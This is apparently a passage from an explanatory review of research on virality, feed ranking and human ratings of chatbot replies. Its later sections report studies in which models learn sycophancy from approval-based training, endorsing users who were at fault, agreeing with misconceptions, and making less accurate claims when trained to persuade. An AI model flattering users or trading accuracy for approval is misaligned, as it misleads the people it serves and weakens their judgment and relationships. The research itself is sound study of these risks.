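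Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false rumours spread more deeply (through longer chains of retweets) and more broadly than true ones. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reexamined this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Large cascades tend to be deep and broad whatever their subject, since a chain of 20 retweets requires at least 20 retweets. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the structural differences almost entirely disappeared. The same method still found differences between cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, so it can detect them.

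False rumours therefore seem to spread in much the same way as true ones, except that each person who sees them is somewhat more likely to pass them on. A small difference in that likelihood can have large effects. If each share leads to 0.8 further shares on average, the average cascade contains 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 shares, including the first. Raising 0.8 to 0.9, an increase of one eighth, doubles the average cascade to 10 shares.

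Share counts can therefore exaggerate how much more people like one kind of message than another. Chatbot ratings don't have this problem, because a thumbs-up doesn't show the reply to anyone else.

### Other topics, platforms and countries

In *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel review how well such findings generalize to other settings. Most of the studies they cover found that negative, high-arousal content spreads most, both on social media and in offline gossip. Most of the exceptions involve positive content outside politics, including advertisements, science findings and tweets about archaeology. Rathje and Van Bavel found no study in which calm, positive content spread most.

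*Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, got more retweets when they used negative language. But when *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined tweets that mentioned research articles, each positive word was associated with 7.5 percent more retweets, and negative words had no clear effect. Politics doesn't fully explain the difference, because Berger and Milkman found that positive articles were shared more at a newspaper full of political news, while *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the opposite. People may simply email different kinds of articles to relatives than they post in public.

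What people share also varies by country, although most of the research uses English-language data from Western countries. Rathje and Van Bavel cite evidence that high-arousal negative content is more contagious in the United States, while high-arousal positive content is more contagious in Japan. In Spain, affection for one's own party spread better on Twitter than hatred of the other party. The pattern can also change quickly within one country. In Ukraine, hostility towards the out-group predicted engagement better than solidarity with the in-group until the Russian invasion of 2022, after which solidarity was the better predictor.

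Something similar happened in the United States in July 2024, after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* found that hostility was usually the best predictor of engagement for supporters of both parties, but expressions of solidarity became much more predictive right after these events.

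The link between arousal and sharing seems to generalise better than the link between hostility and sharing. Readers in Japan and the United States apparently spread different emotions, but in both countries they spread strong ones. The large effect of naming political opponents may depend heavily on the setting, because almost all of the data come from the United States in the years before the 2020 election.

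### Ranking, authors and sharers

Platforms complicate all of these comparisons because they decide how many people see each post. Suppose 1 percent of the people who see any tweet share it, and the platform shows an angry tweet to 2,000 people but a calm one to 1,000. The angry tweet gets 20 shares and the calm one gets 10, even though readers are equally willing to share both. Controlling for the author's follower count doesn't solve this, because the ranking algorithm determines how many of those followers see the tweet.

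Share counts can reflect what a platform's algorithm promotes as well as what users prefer. Rathje and Van Bavel describe an audit of X's algorithm, which found that it amplified emotionally charged political posts and hostility towards the out-group more than users said they wanted. If an algorithm promotes angry posts because similar ones did well in the past, a small initial preference can turn into a large gap in shares. Logged chatbot ratings are easier to interpret in this respect because the company knows how many users saw each reply.

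Differences between authors can also confound the results. Someone who writes angry tweets may also have more partisan followers or post at busier times. Comparing several tweets by the same person would help, but 70 percent of the users in the 2017 study of moral-emotional words had only one tweet in the data. Negative and toxic posts also have a larger advantage when public figures write them than when ordinary users do, according to research that Rathje and Van Bavel cite.

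The people who share are not typical users either. By one estimate in Rathje and Van Bavel's review, about 0.1 percent of Twitter users shared roughly 80 percent of the misinformation there. Such a small group could make a kind of post spread widely even if almost everyone else disliked it. In a survey of 511 Americans, participants thought that divisive content goes viral, but that positive, accurate and nuanced content should. Rathje and Van Bavel call this the paradox of virality. Part of the gap may come from participants giving answers that make them look good. But another study in the review found that hostile tweets got more likes in total but fewer likes per retweet, which suggests that much of their wider audience did not approve of them.

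Topic is the hardest factor to separate from wording. People write angrily about things that make them angry, which are often important in their own right. A regression can control for broad subjects such as health or business, but two business articles from the same day can still differ in what makes a story worth passing on. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to write several versions of the same story and randomly assign readers to them.

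## Randomised studies of headlines, feeds and sharing

The news site Upworthy ran thousands of such experiments to get more clicks. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. Upworthy then showed the most promising ones to random groups of visitors and counted how many clicked. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015. They covered 53,699 headlines, with 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks.

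### Headlines that people click

In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. The average headline got 52 clicks, so a negative word added about one click. Rathje and colleagues found a much larger effect in political posts, where each negative word was associated with 14 percent more sharing.

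The results for particular emotions don't fit the arousal account. If arousal drove clicks, angry and fearful words should have raised them and sad words should have lowered them. Instead, an increase of one standard deviation in sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7 percent, and the same increase in fearful words lowered them by 0.7 percent. Joyful words lowered the odds by 0.9 percent. Angry words had no detectable effect, and the estimate rules out an effect much larger than 0.3 percent in either direction. Berger and Milkman's small experiments, which varied the emotion in a story directly, had found that sadness made people less willing to share, but they asked people what they would share rather than measuring clicks.

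Moral words also lowered the odds of a click, by about 2.4 percent for each one-standard-deviation increase. Negative words attracted fewer extra clicks when a headline also contained moral words.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that privacy may explain why the results for clicks differ from those for sharing, since nobody sees which headlines people click. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply is private too, so these results weaken the prediction that angry or alarmed replies will earn more thumbs-ups. They don't disprove it, because people click a headline before they read the story but rate a chatbot's reply after they have seen it. Withholding information can therefore attract clicks to a headline, but it would mostly annoy people using a chatbot.

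Upworthy randomly assigned whole headlines, and the headlines for one story often differed in many ways. In one test, Upworthy used one headline to ask readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss, and another for the same story to ask for 12 minutes of their time in support of the troops. The first got clicks from 0.92 percent of viewers and the second from 0.21 percent. The first has a negative word and the second a positive one, but the first also tells readers what the story is about. Robertson and colleagues controlled for length and reading difficulty, but those controls don't account for that difference. Comparing headlines for the same story rules out its topic as an explanation, but the tests can't show that the negative word itself caused the extra clicks.

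Click rates also fell steadily over Upworthy's life. Robertson and colleagues think its style may have worked best while it was new to readers. The decline is consistent with people tiring of a formula, as they may tire of a compliment that a chatbot repeats, but many other things changed over those two years.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two Twitter feeds to separate what readers like from what the platform shows them. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order.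 Each participant served as their own comparison, but the audit didn't randomly assign people to feeds.

Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether the user would retweet, reply or linger for at least two minutes. The tweets it picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. For political tweets alone, the gap in expressed anger was 0.75. The algorithm's picks also made readers feel angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations. Since participants had chosen whom to follow, their choice of accounts can't explain these differences.

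Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants very slightly preferred the algorithm's picks across all topics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's A/B tests had found that the engagement-based feed increased the time people spent on the platform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, likewise found that engagement rose when they randomly switched users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one. A company that judged the two feeds by usage would therefore choose the algorithmic one, even though users said they wanted its political tweets less.

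In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from what users said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly 20 tweets. This feed was less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common among the political tweets as before. The feed did not clearly change readers' feelings about either side compared with the engagement-based feed. On reflection, people apparently still want to hear from their own side. The taste for agreement is often described as an impulse, but if it is also a considered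 preference, chatbot users who think before giving a thumbs-up will reward agreement too.

When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues gave priority to those without hostility towards the other side, instead of choosing among them at random. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Each tweet had only three possible answers, so ties must have been common and the tie-break could affect many tweets. The feed was also drawn from a pool of only about 20 tweets, about half of them picked by engagement ranking. A larger pool might have included more civil tweets from the other side that readers would have welcomed.

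How well engagement reflects people's values also depends on the type of engagement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values people said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts on X. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. People's likes matched their stated values fairly well, at 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans, and their reposts matched better still. Their replies hardly matched at all, at −0.07 and 0.06, perhaps because people often reply to object. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

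This study was observational, and its result for replies is based on only about 65 replies. Still, the explanation is plausible, and chatbot users who send another message may also be objecting to the chatbot's last answer.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) randomised changes to people's X feeds without the platform's cooperation. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 participants used X with a browser extension that could reorder posts as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight.

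Participants saw an unaltered feed for three days. For the next week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, while others saw extra hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
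|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

A change of two degrees in warmth is similar to the change in American partisan hostility over about three years. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Oddly, a 23 percent increase in exposure had as large an effect as a 91 percent cut. The added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they took the participant's side, or the similarity may be partly luck. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly.

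Companies may worry that calmer feeds get less use. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on sessions, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect would be small. Their data don't quite support that conclusion. Participants who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 percent in the control group. Because the rate doubled without reaching significance, the result mainly shows that the study had too few reposts to measure the effect well. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version published in *Science* in 2025 reports that people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

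Hostile posts did not get more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that hostile posts appear more engaging in observational studies partly because they are political.

A larger experiment gives a better estimate of the lost usage. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms, which reordered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People with the alternative feeds also reported more negative experiences on social media, and their well-being did not improve.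 The changes in polarization and usage were both small, so lost usage would be a weak reason for a platform to reject such a ranking.

### Learning outrage from likes

Ranking selects among existing posts, but likes can also change what people write next, which is the closest human parallel to training a chatbot on reactions. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, using about 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 people. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish.

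When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day they tweeted. This estimate controls for how much the person tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week and how much feedback their other tweets got. The effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

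Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 120 people in each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented social network. Half of the participants saw mostly tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none that did. Participants then chose one of two political tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral, and saw how many likes it received. They did this 30 times, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

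In one experiment, participants read tweets from either an outraged or a neutral network, then repeatedly chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average in both networks. Participants' first choices matched what they had just read. Those from the outraged network favoured outrage by about five to one, while those from the neutral network favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. The likes then moved both groups toward outrage, raising the odds of choosing it by about 10 percent per trial for people from the neutral network and about 4 percent for people from the outraged one.

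The other experiment rewarded each group for posting whatever was normal in its network. People who earned likes for neutral tweets learned to post them at least as readily as those rewarded for outrage learned to post it, so outrage isn't especially easy to teach. It spreads on Twitter because audiences there reward it, and an audience that rewarded restraint could teach it in the same way.

The parallel with chatbots is fairly close. Scrolling through the network's tweets resembles fine-tuning on example replies, which sets the starting point, and the likes resemble the reward. But people on the real Twitter have their own opinions, and doubling their feedback moved them by only a few percent. In training, only the KL penalty and any other rewards and data the developer includes limit how far a model moves.

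People and reward models also learn differently from missing feedback. A reward model trained on hearts learns from every response that doesn't get one. In both of the Twitter samples that Brady and colleagues studied, unexpectedly high feedback was associated with more outrage the next day, but unexpectedly low feedback was associated with less outrage in only one. They suggest that users don't notice the likes they don't receive.

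### Sharing without thinking about accuracy

In 2021, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues argued that people can spread falsehoods without preferring them, because many aren't thinking about accuracy when they decide what to share. People asked to judge headlines are often quite good at telling true from false, and an overwhelming majority say it is important to share only accurate news. But when asked which headlines they would share, they distinguish much less between true and false ones.

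*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains how an experiment can distinguish these possibilities. If people knowingly share falsehoods to troll or cause chaos, a reminder about accuracy should change little. If they have neglected to consider accuracy, the reminder should help. A typical prompt asks participants to rate the accuracy of one unrelated, politically neutral headline before they see the others. It doesn't tell them which of the later headlines are true.

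Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments of this kind that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included unpublished experiments, so selective publication can't explain the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share looked like this:

| | No prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
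| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |

The prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by about 10 percent and had no significant effect on true ones, so they did not merely make people reluctant to share anything. The gap between willingness to share true and false headlines grew by 72 percent, but it was small to begin with. Even without a prompt, people were more willing to share the true headlines, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues found the opposite on Twitter with a different selection of stories.

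Pennycook and colleagues also tested the approach outside surveys, by sending accuracy prompts to Twitter users who had been sharing low-quality news. Pennycook and Rand describe this field experiment as a success, and report that other groups have replicated the basic effect in preregistered studies. Other researchers questioned how long the effect lasts. In the pooled data, it did not fade significantly from one headline to the next, but those data cover only the length of a survey, so they don't show that a prompt improves what someone shares days later.

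A 10 percent drop leaves most of the willingness to share false headlines intact. One brief prompt may not have corrected all the inattention, since experiments that combined this headline-rating task with further prompts lowered sharing by 16.5 percent. Other participants may have believed the false headlines, or liked them enough not to care whether they were true. These experiments therefore show that inattention is one cause of sharing falsehoods, but not that it is the main one.

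Different causes need different remedies. A prompt at the moment of sharing can address inattention. *I Think This News Is Accurate* found that asking people to endorse a story's accuracy as they shared it reduced the sharing of fake news and increased the sharing of real news. The same approach might help when a chatbot user gives a thumbs-up to a fluent answer without considering whether it is right. It would do little for a user who has no way to check the answer and needs evidence first. If a user knows that a reply is too kind to their business plan and likes it anyway, the rating accurately records their preference, and a company that wants something else from its model would have to change how it uses the rating.

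## Experiments on how people rate chatbot replies

Researchers can change one feature of a chatbot's replies and see how ratings change. They can also measure outcomes that ratings should reflect, such as whether people got the right answer or apologised to a friend. Most of these experiments study sycophancy, and the earliest used judgments from paid annotators.

### What annotators preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had collected for training. An annotator had marked the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive, and a logistic regression predicted the annotator's choice from those features alone. The regression was right on 71.3 percent of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as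 a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred, though not always the top one. Truthful replies also had an advantage. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can turn an effect of that size into a large change in the model's replies. A reward model that has learned a 56 percent preference for one kind of reply scores it 0.24 higher. With β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of that kind of reply by about 11, enough to raise it from 20 percent of replies to 74 percent.

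Those replies could differ in several features at once, so the regression has the same weakness as the studies of retweets. For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The replies either agreed convincingly, corrected the user without detail, or corrected the user and explained why.

The reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 version of Anthropic's chatbot, scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. Corrections with an explanation usually scored above the agreeing reply, and even on the hardest misconceptions they scored below it only 45 percent of the time. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

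Crowdworkers without internet access compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so live users may well choose the agreeing reply more often. The large gap between bare and explained corrections suggests that developers can make corrections more popular by explaining them well. Some of that gap may come from length and polish, though, because people wrote the bare corrections and a model wrote the explained ones.

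Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. For example, the researchers tested whether a model would go along with a user who attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. The model did this less often when they used best-of-N sampling on an earlier model, but more often during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The same reward model can apparently make such behaviour more or less common, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the training method.

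### Advice about personal conflicts

A user's account of a quarrel is harder to check than a misconception, which has a correct answer that someone could look up. The user is often the only source of information and has a stake in the verdict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on who was in the wrong. When the voters had blamed the poster, eleven leading models still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 percent of cases on average.

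The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

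| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Endorsement also raised trust in the adviser. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those whose adviser had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose adviser had endorsed them. All the effects in the table are smallest in the live chat. The live chat is also closest to ordinary use, because its chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

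Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those chatbots were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users had little sign that anything was missing. Someone who gives such a reply a thumbs-up may believe they are rewarding good judgment.

These experiments were weakened by the lack of a neutral condition. People may have disliked the disapproval more than they liked the endorsement, and the disapproving replies may have made them more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider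 their perspective less than the neutral one did. So some of the difference in conduct that Cheng and colleagues found may be a benefit of disapproval rather than a harm of sycophancy.

People still preferred agreement when the alternative was a neutral chatbot. In a study of 391 people who wanted advice on a personal situation, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher on emotional support, by 0.54 standard deviations, and on validation, by 0.73. Their ratings of practical advice and new perspective did not differ significantly. In another study, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6 percent of the time. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

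Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it. The results give some evidence that users don't tire of agreement that quickly. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood and consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the other two chatbots did. But the researchers reset the chat history each time and the topics changed, so this doesn't show how people would react to hearing the same compliment repeatedly.

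By the end of the experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70). A rating of a single reply would be very unlikely to pick up this kind of effect, because it builds up over weeks and concerns the user's friends and family.

A related experiment suggests that people may also think less when a chatbot agrees with them. In *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default behaviour. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth. The default model had much the same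 effects as the validating one.

The study measured learning by self-report, and people can be wrong about whether they have learned something. Different measures of "engagement" would also probably have favoured different chatbots. A company that counted the words users typed would have favoured the challenging chatbot, because users wrote it longer messages, while one that asked about enjoyment or measured return visits would probably have favoured the validating one.

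### How much agreement people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence against the idea that people simply like flattery. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a version prompted to be more sycophantic.

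The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and it was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. But people who talked to it moved away from their initial leaning on average, and on tasks with a correct answer their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's agreeable replies still contained enough useful information and considerations users had neglected to outweigh the flattery. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leaning.

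The more sycophantic version lost this benefit. Participants rated it as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, and they were somewhat less willing to use it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. Their answer about using it again could affect which chatbot they got for a later decision. Yet the more sycophantic version left people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did.

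The three studies' results can all be correct if ratings rise with agreement up to a point and then fall, because each study compared different levels of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, Ibrahim and colleagues compared endorsement with neutrality, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with an extremely agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of agreement that users rate highest.

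If ratings peak at some level of agreement, agreeing more than that lowers the rating, and the covariance rule predicts selection for less agreement. Selection on average ratings would therefore bring a model to the peak and keep it there, instead of making it ever more flattering. The model would still be biased at the peak, since the ordinary chatbot in this experiment argued mostly for the user's side.

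The peak probably depends on the subject. A person deciding how to invest a small sum has a reason to want counterarguments and little need to feel understood. The reverse may be true for a personal problem, and 55 percent of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the chatbot prompted to be sycophantic. The other 45 percent chose the neutral or the challenging one, so users also disagree a lot in ways that a single average doesn't show.

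### Warmth, confidence and length

Sycophantic replies are often also warm, so the two are easy to confuse. Cheng and colleagues separated them in one experiment by writing each reply in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality or how likely they were to return. People seem to have rewarded being told they were in the right, regardless of tone. The experiment varied warmth rather than arousal, so it doesn't test the prediction that excited replies earn more thumbs-ups.

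Tone may matter more for facts that users don't already know. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar attributes this to conversational replies seeming tailored to the user's question.

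Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that trains a model to be friendly could therefore also make it sycophantic, even if users didn't rate friendly or sycophantic replies more highly.

A confident tone also affects judgments of accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, prompted models to write more or less assertively and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive writing. This bias is harder to correct than a preference for confident replies, because if developers ask annotators to score accuracy separately, those scores are biased too.

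Length has a similar effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, even when it was no more accurate. The explained corrections in the misconception experiment were presumably also longer than the bare ones, but they deserved their higher scores. Raters are often right to reward detail, but a model trained on their ratings can learn to add detail even when it doesn't help.

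Raters often can't tell which of these features they are responding to. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problem-solving tasks with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like depth of explanation, formatting or tone. Yet half of the 24 described real chatbots contradicting themselves to agree with the user. Some people apparently knew about sycophancy in general but didn't recognise it in their own conversation. Asking users why they gave a reply a thumbs-up may therefore reveal little about what they were responding to.

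### Approval and persuasion

Approval is what a person thinks of a reply, and persuasion is how much the reply changes what they believe or do. Advice to see a doctor can persuade a user who resents it, and a user can love a reply that persuades them of nothing because it repeats what they already thought.

Cheng and colleagues changed only the label on a reply, which named either a person or an AI as its author. Participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who believed an AI had written it, and trusted it more. But the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their view of the dispute.

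Persuasion also depends on how much people argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself either as a person or as an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI objected less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that they saw little point in arguing with something that wouldn't change its mind, so they didn't rehearse the reasons for their own view. This explanation doesn't require people to like the AI more. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage shrank, as it also did when participants got a one-way message they couldn't answer.

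The largest study of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in three experiments with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on people's views by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. These methods worked largely by getting the model to use more information, and where they made it more persuasive, they also made its factual claims less accurate.

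The experiments measured changes in political views, so they don't directly show what thumbs-up ratings reward. Training a model on approval would give it little reward for challenging anyone's politics. But training for approval and training for persuasion could both reward claims that merely look like evidence, because a reply full of specific claims may seem well informed to someone who has no time to check them.

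Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes a study in which participants rated empathetic replies from an AI as better than replies from humans, and felt more heard and cared for, but still preferred to receive empathy from a human. A company comparing two versions of its own chatbot wouldn't detect this preference, since both versions are AI. It could see the effect in retention if users who rated the replies highly stopped using the chatbot and talked to friends instead.

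### When raters can tell that an answer is right

Raters do give some weight to accuracy. Annotators in the 2023 preference data favoured truthful replies, crowdworkers tended to prefer explained corrections to convincing falsehoods, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more informative chatbot more useful. In each case, though, people could reward only the accuracy they could recognise.

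People often don't look for errors in an AI's answers. Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes research in which 1,372 people accepted an AI's faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it only 19.7 percent of the time. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that people with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers than those without it, even though the AI was wrong half the time.

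In another of these experiments, the researchers offered small payments for correct answers and told people immediately whether they had been right. This made participants 19 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI successfully when it was wrong. The payments gave people a reason to check and the feedback showed them when they had failed to, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The experiment also measured whether people followed the AI, not how they rated it, and someone might catch a mistake without giving a thumbs-down. Still, the result shows that people could spot many of the errors. Liao and Sundar similarly found that giving people tools to verify a chatbot's claims made them more sceptical.

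For six kinds of request, the table shows what could reveal a mistake and when:

| The user asks for | What could show that the reply is wrong | When the user could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A short program | Running it | Before rating, if they run it first |
| A fact with a source | Opening the source | Before rating, if they take the trouble |
| A view on something they wrongly believe | A clear explanation of the mistake | While reading, if they can follow it |
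| An obscure fact without a source | Nothing in the conversation | Perhaps never |
| Advice about a quarrel | The other person's reaction | Hours or days later |
| An opinion on a business plan | Whether the business makes money | Months or years later |

For requests near the top of the table, a company can make ratings depend more on accuracy by changing the product, for instance by running the code before asking for a rating. For requests near the bottom, users can only rate how good the advice sounded, unless the company asks them again later.

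Even an immediately available check helps only users who can interpret the result. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the chatbot told one novice that the problem was overfitting, meaning that a statistical model has fitted its training data too closely. The novice still didn't believe this by the end of the session and rated the chatbot's reliability as low. The researchers present this as a case of under-reliance, or trusting a chatbot too little.

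## Ratings left by users of deployed chatbots

Users of a released chatbot rate replies only when they want to, often about something that matters to them, whereas people in an experiment rate replies because a researcher asks them to. Companies seldom publish users' ratings. The most detailed analysis of them is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, who worked at Anthropic, wrote with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. Sharma also led the 2023 study of annotators' preferences.

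### Rated conversations with Claude

The team sampled 563,612 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which a user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Of these ratings, 79.8 percent were thumbs-up. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations.

The models graded each conversation on three kinds of risk, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation has reality distortion potential if the chatbot could lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them. It has value judgment distortion potential if the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person, and action distortion potential if the user leaves personal decisions to it, such as what to write to a partner. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the models' grades were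 within one level of a human's grade, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns in every subject area, so more generous ratings for relationship advice than for code can't explain the result.

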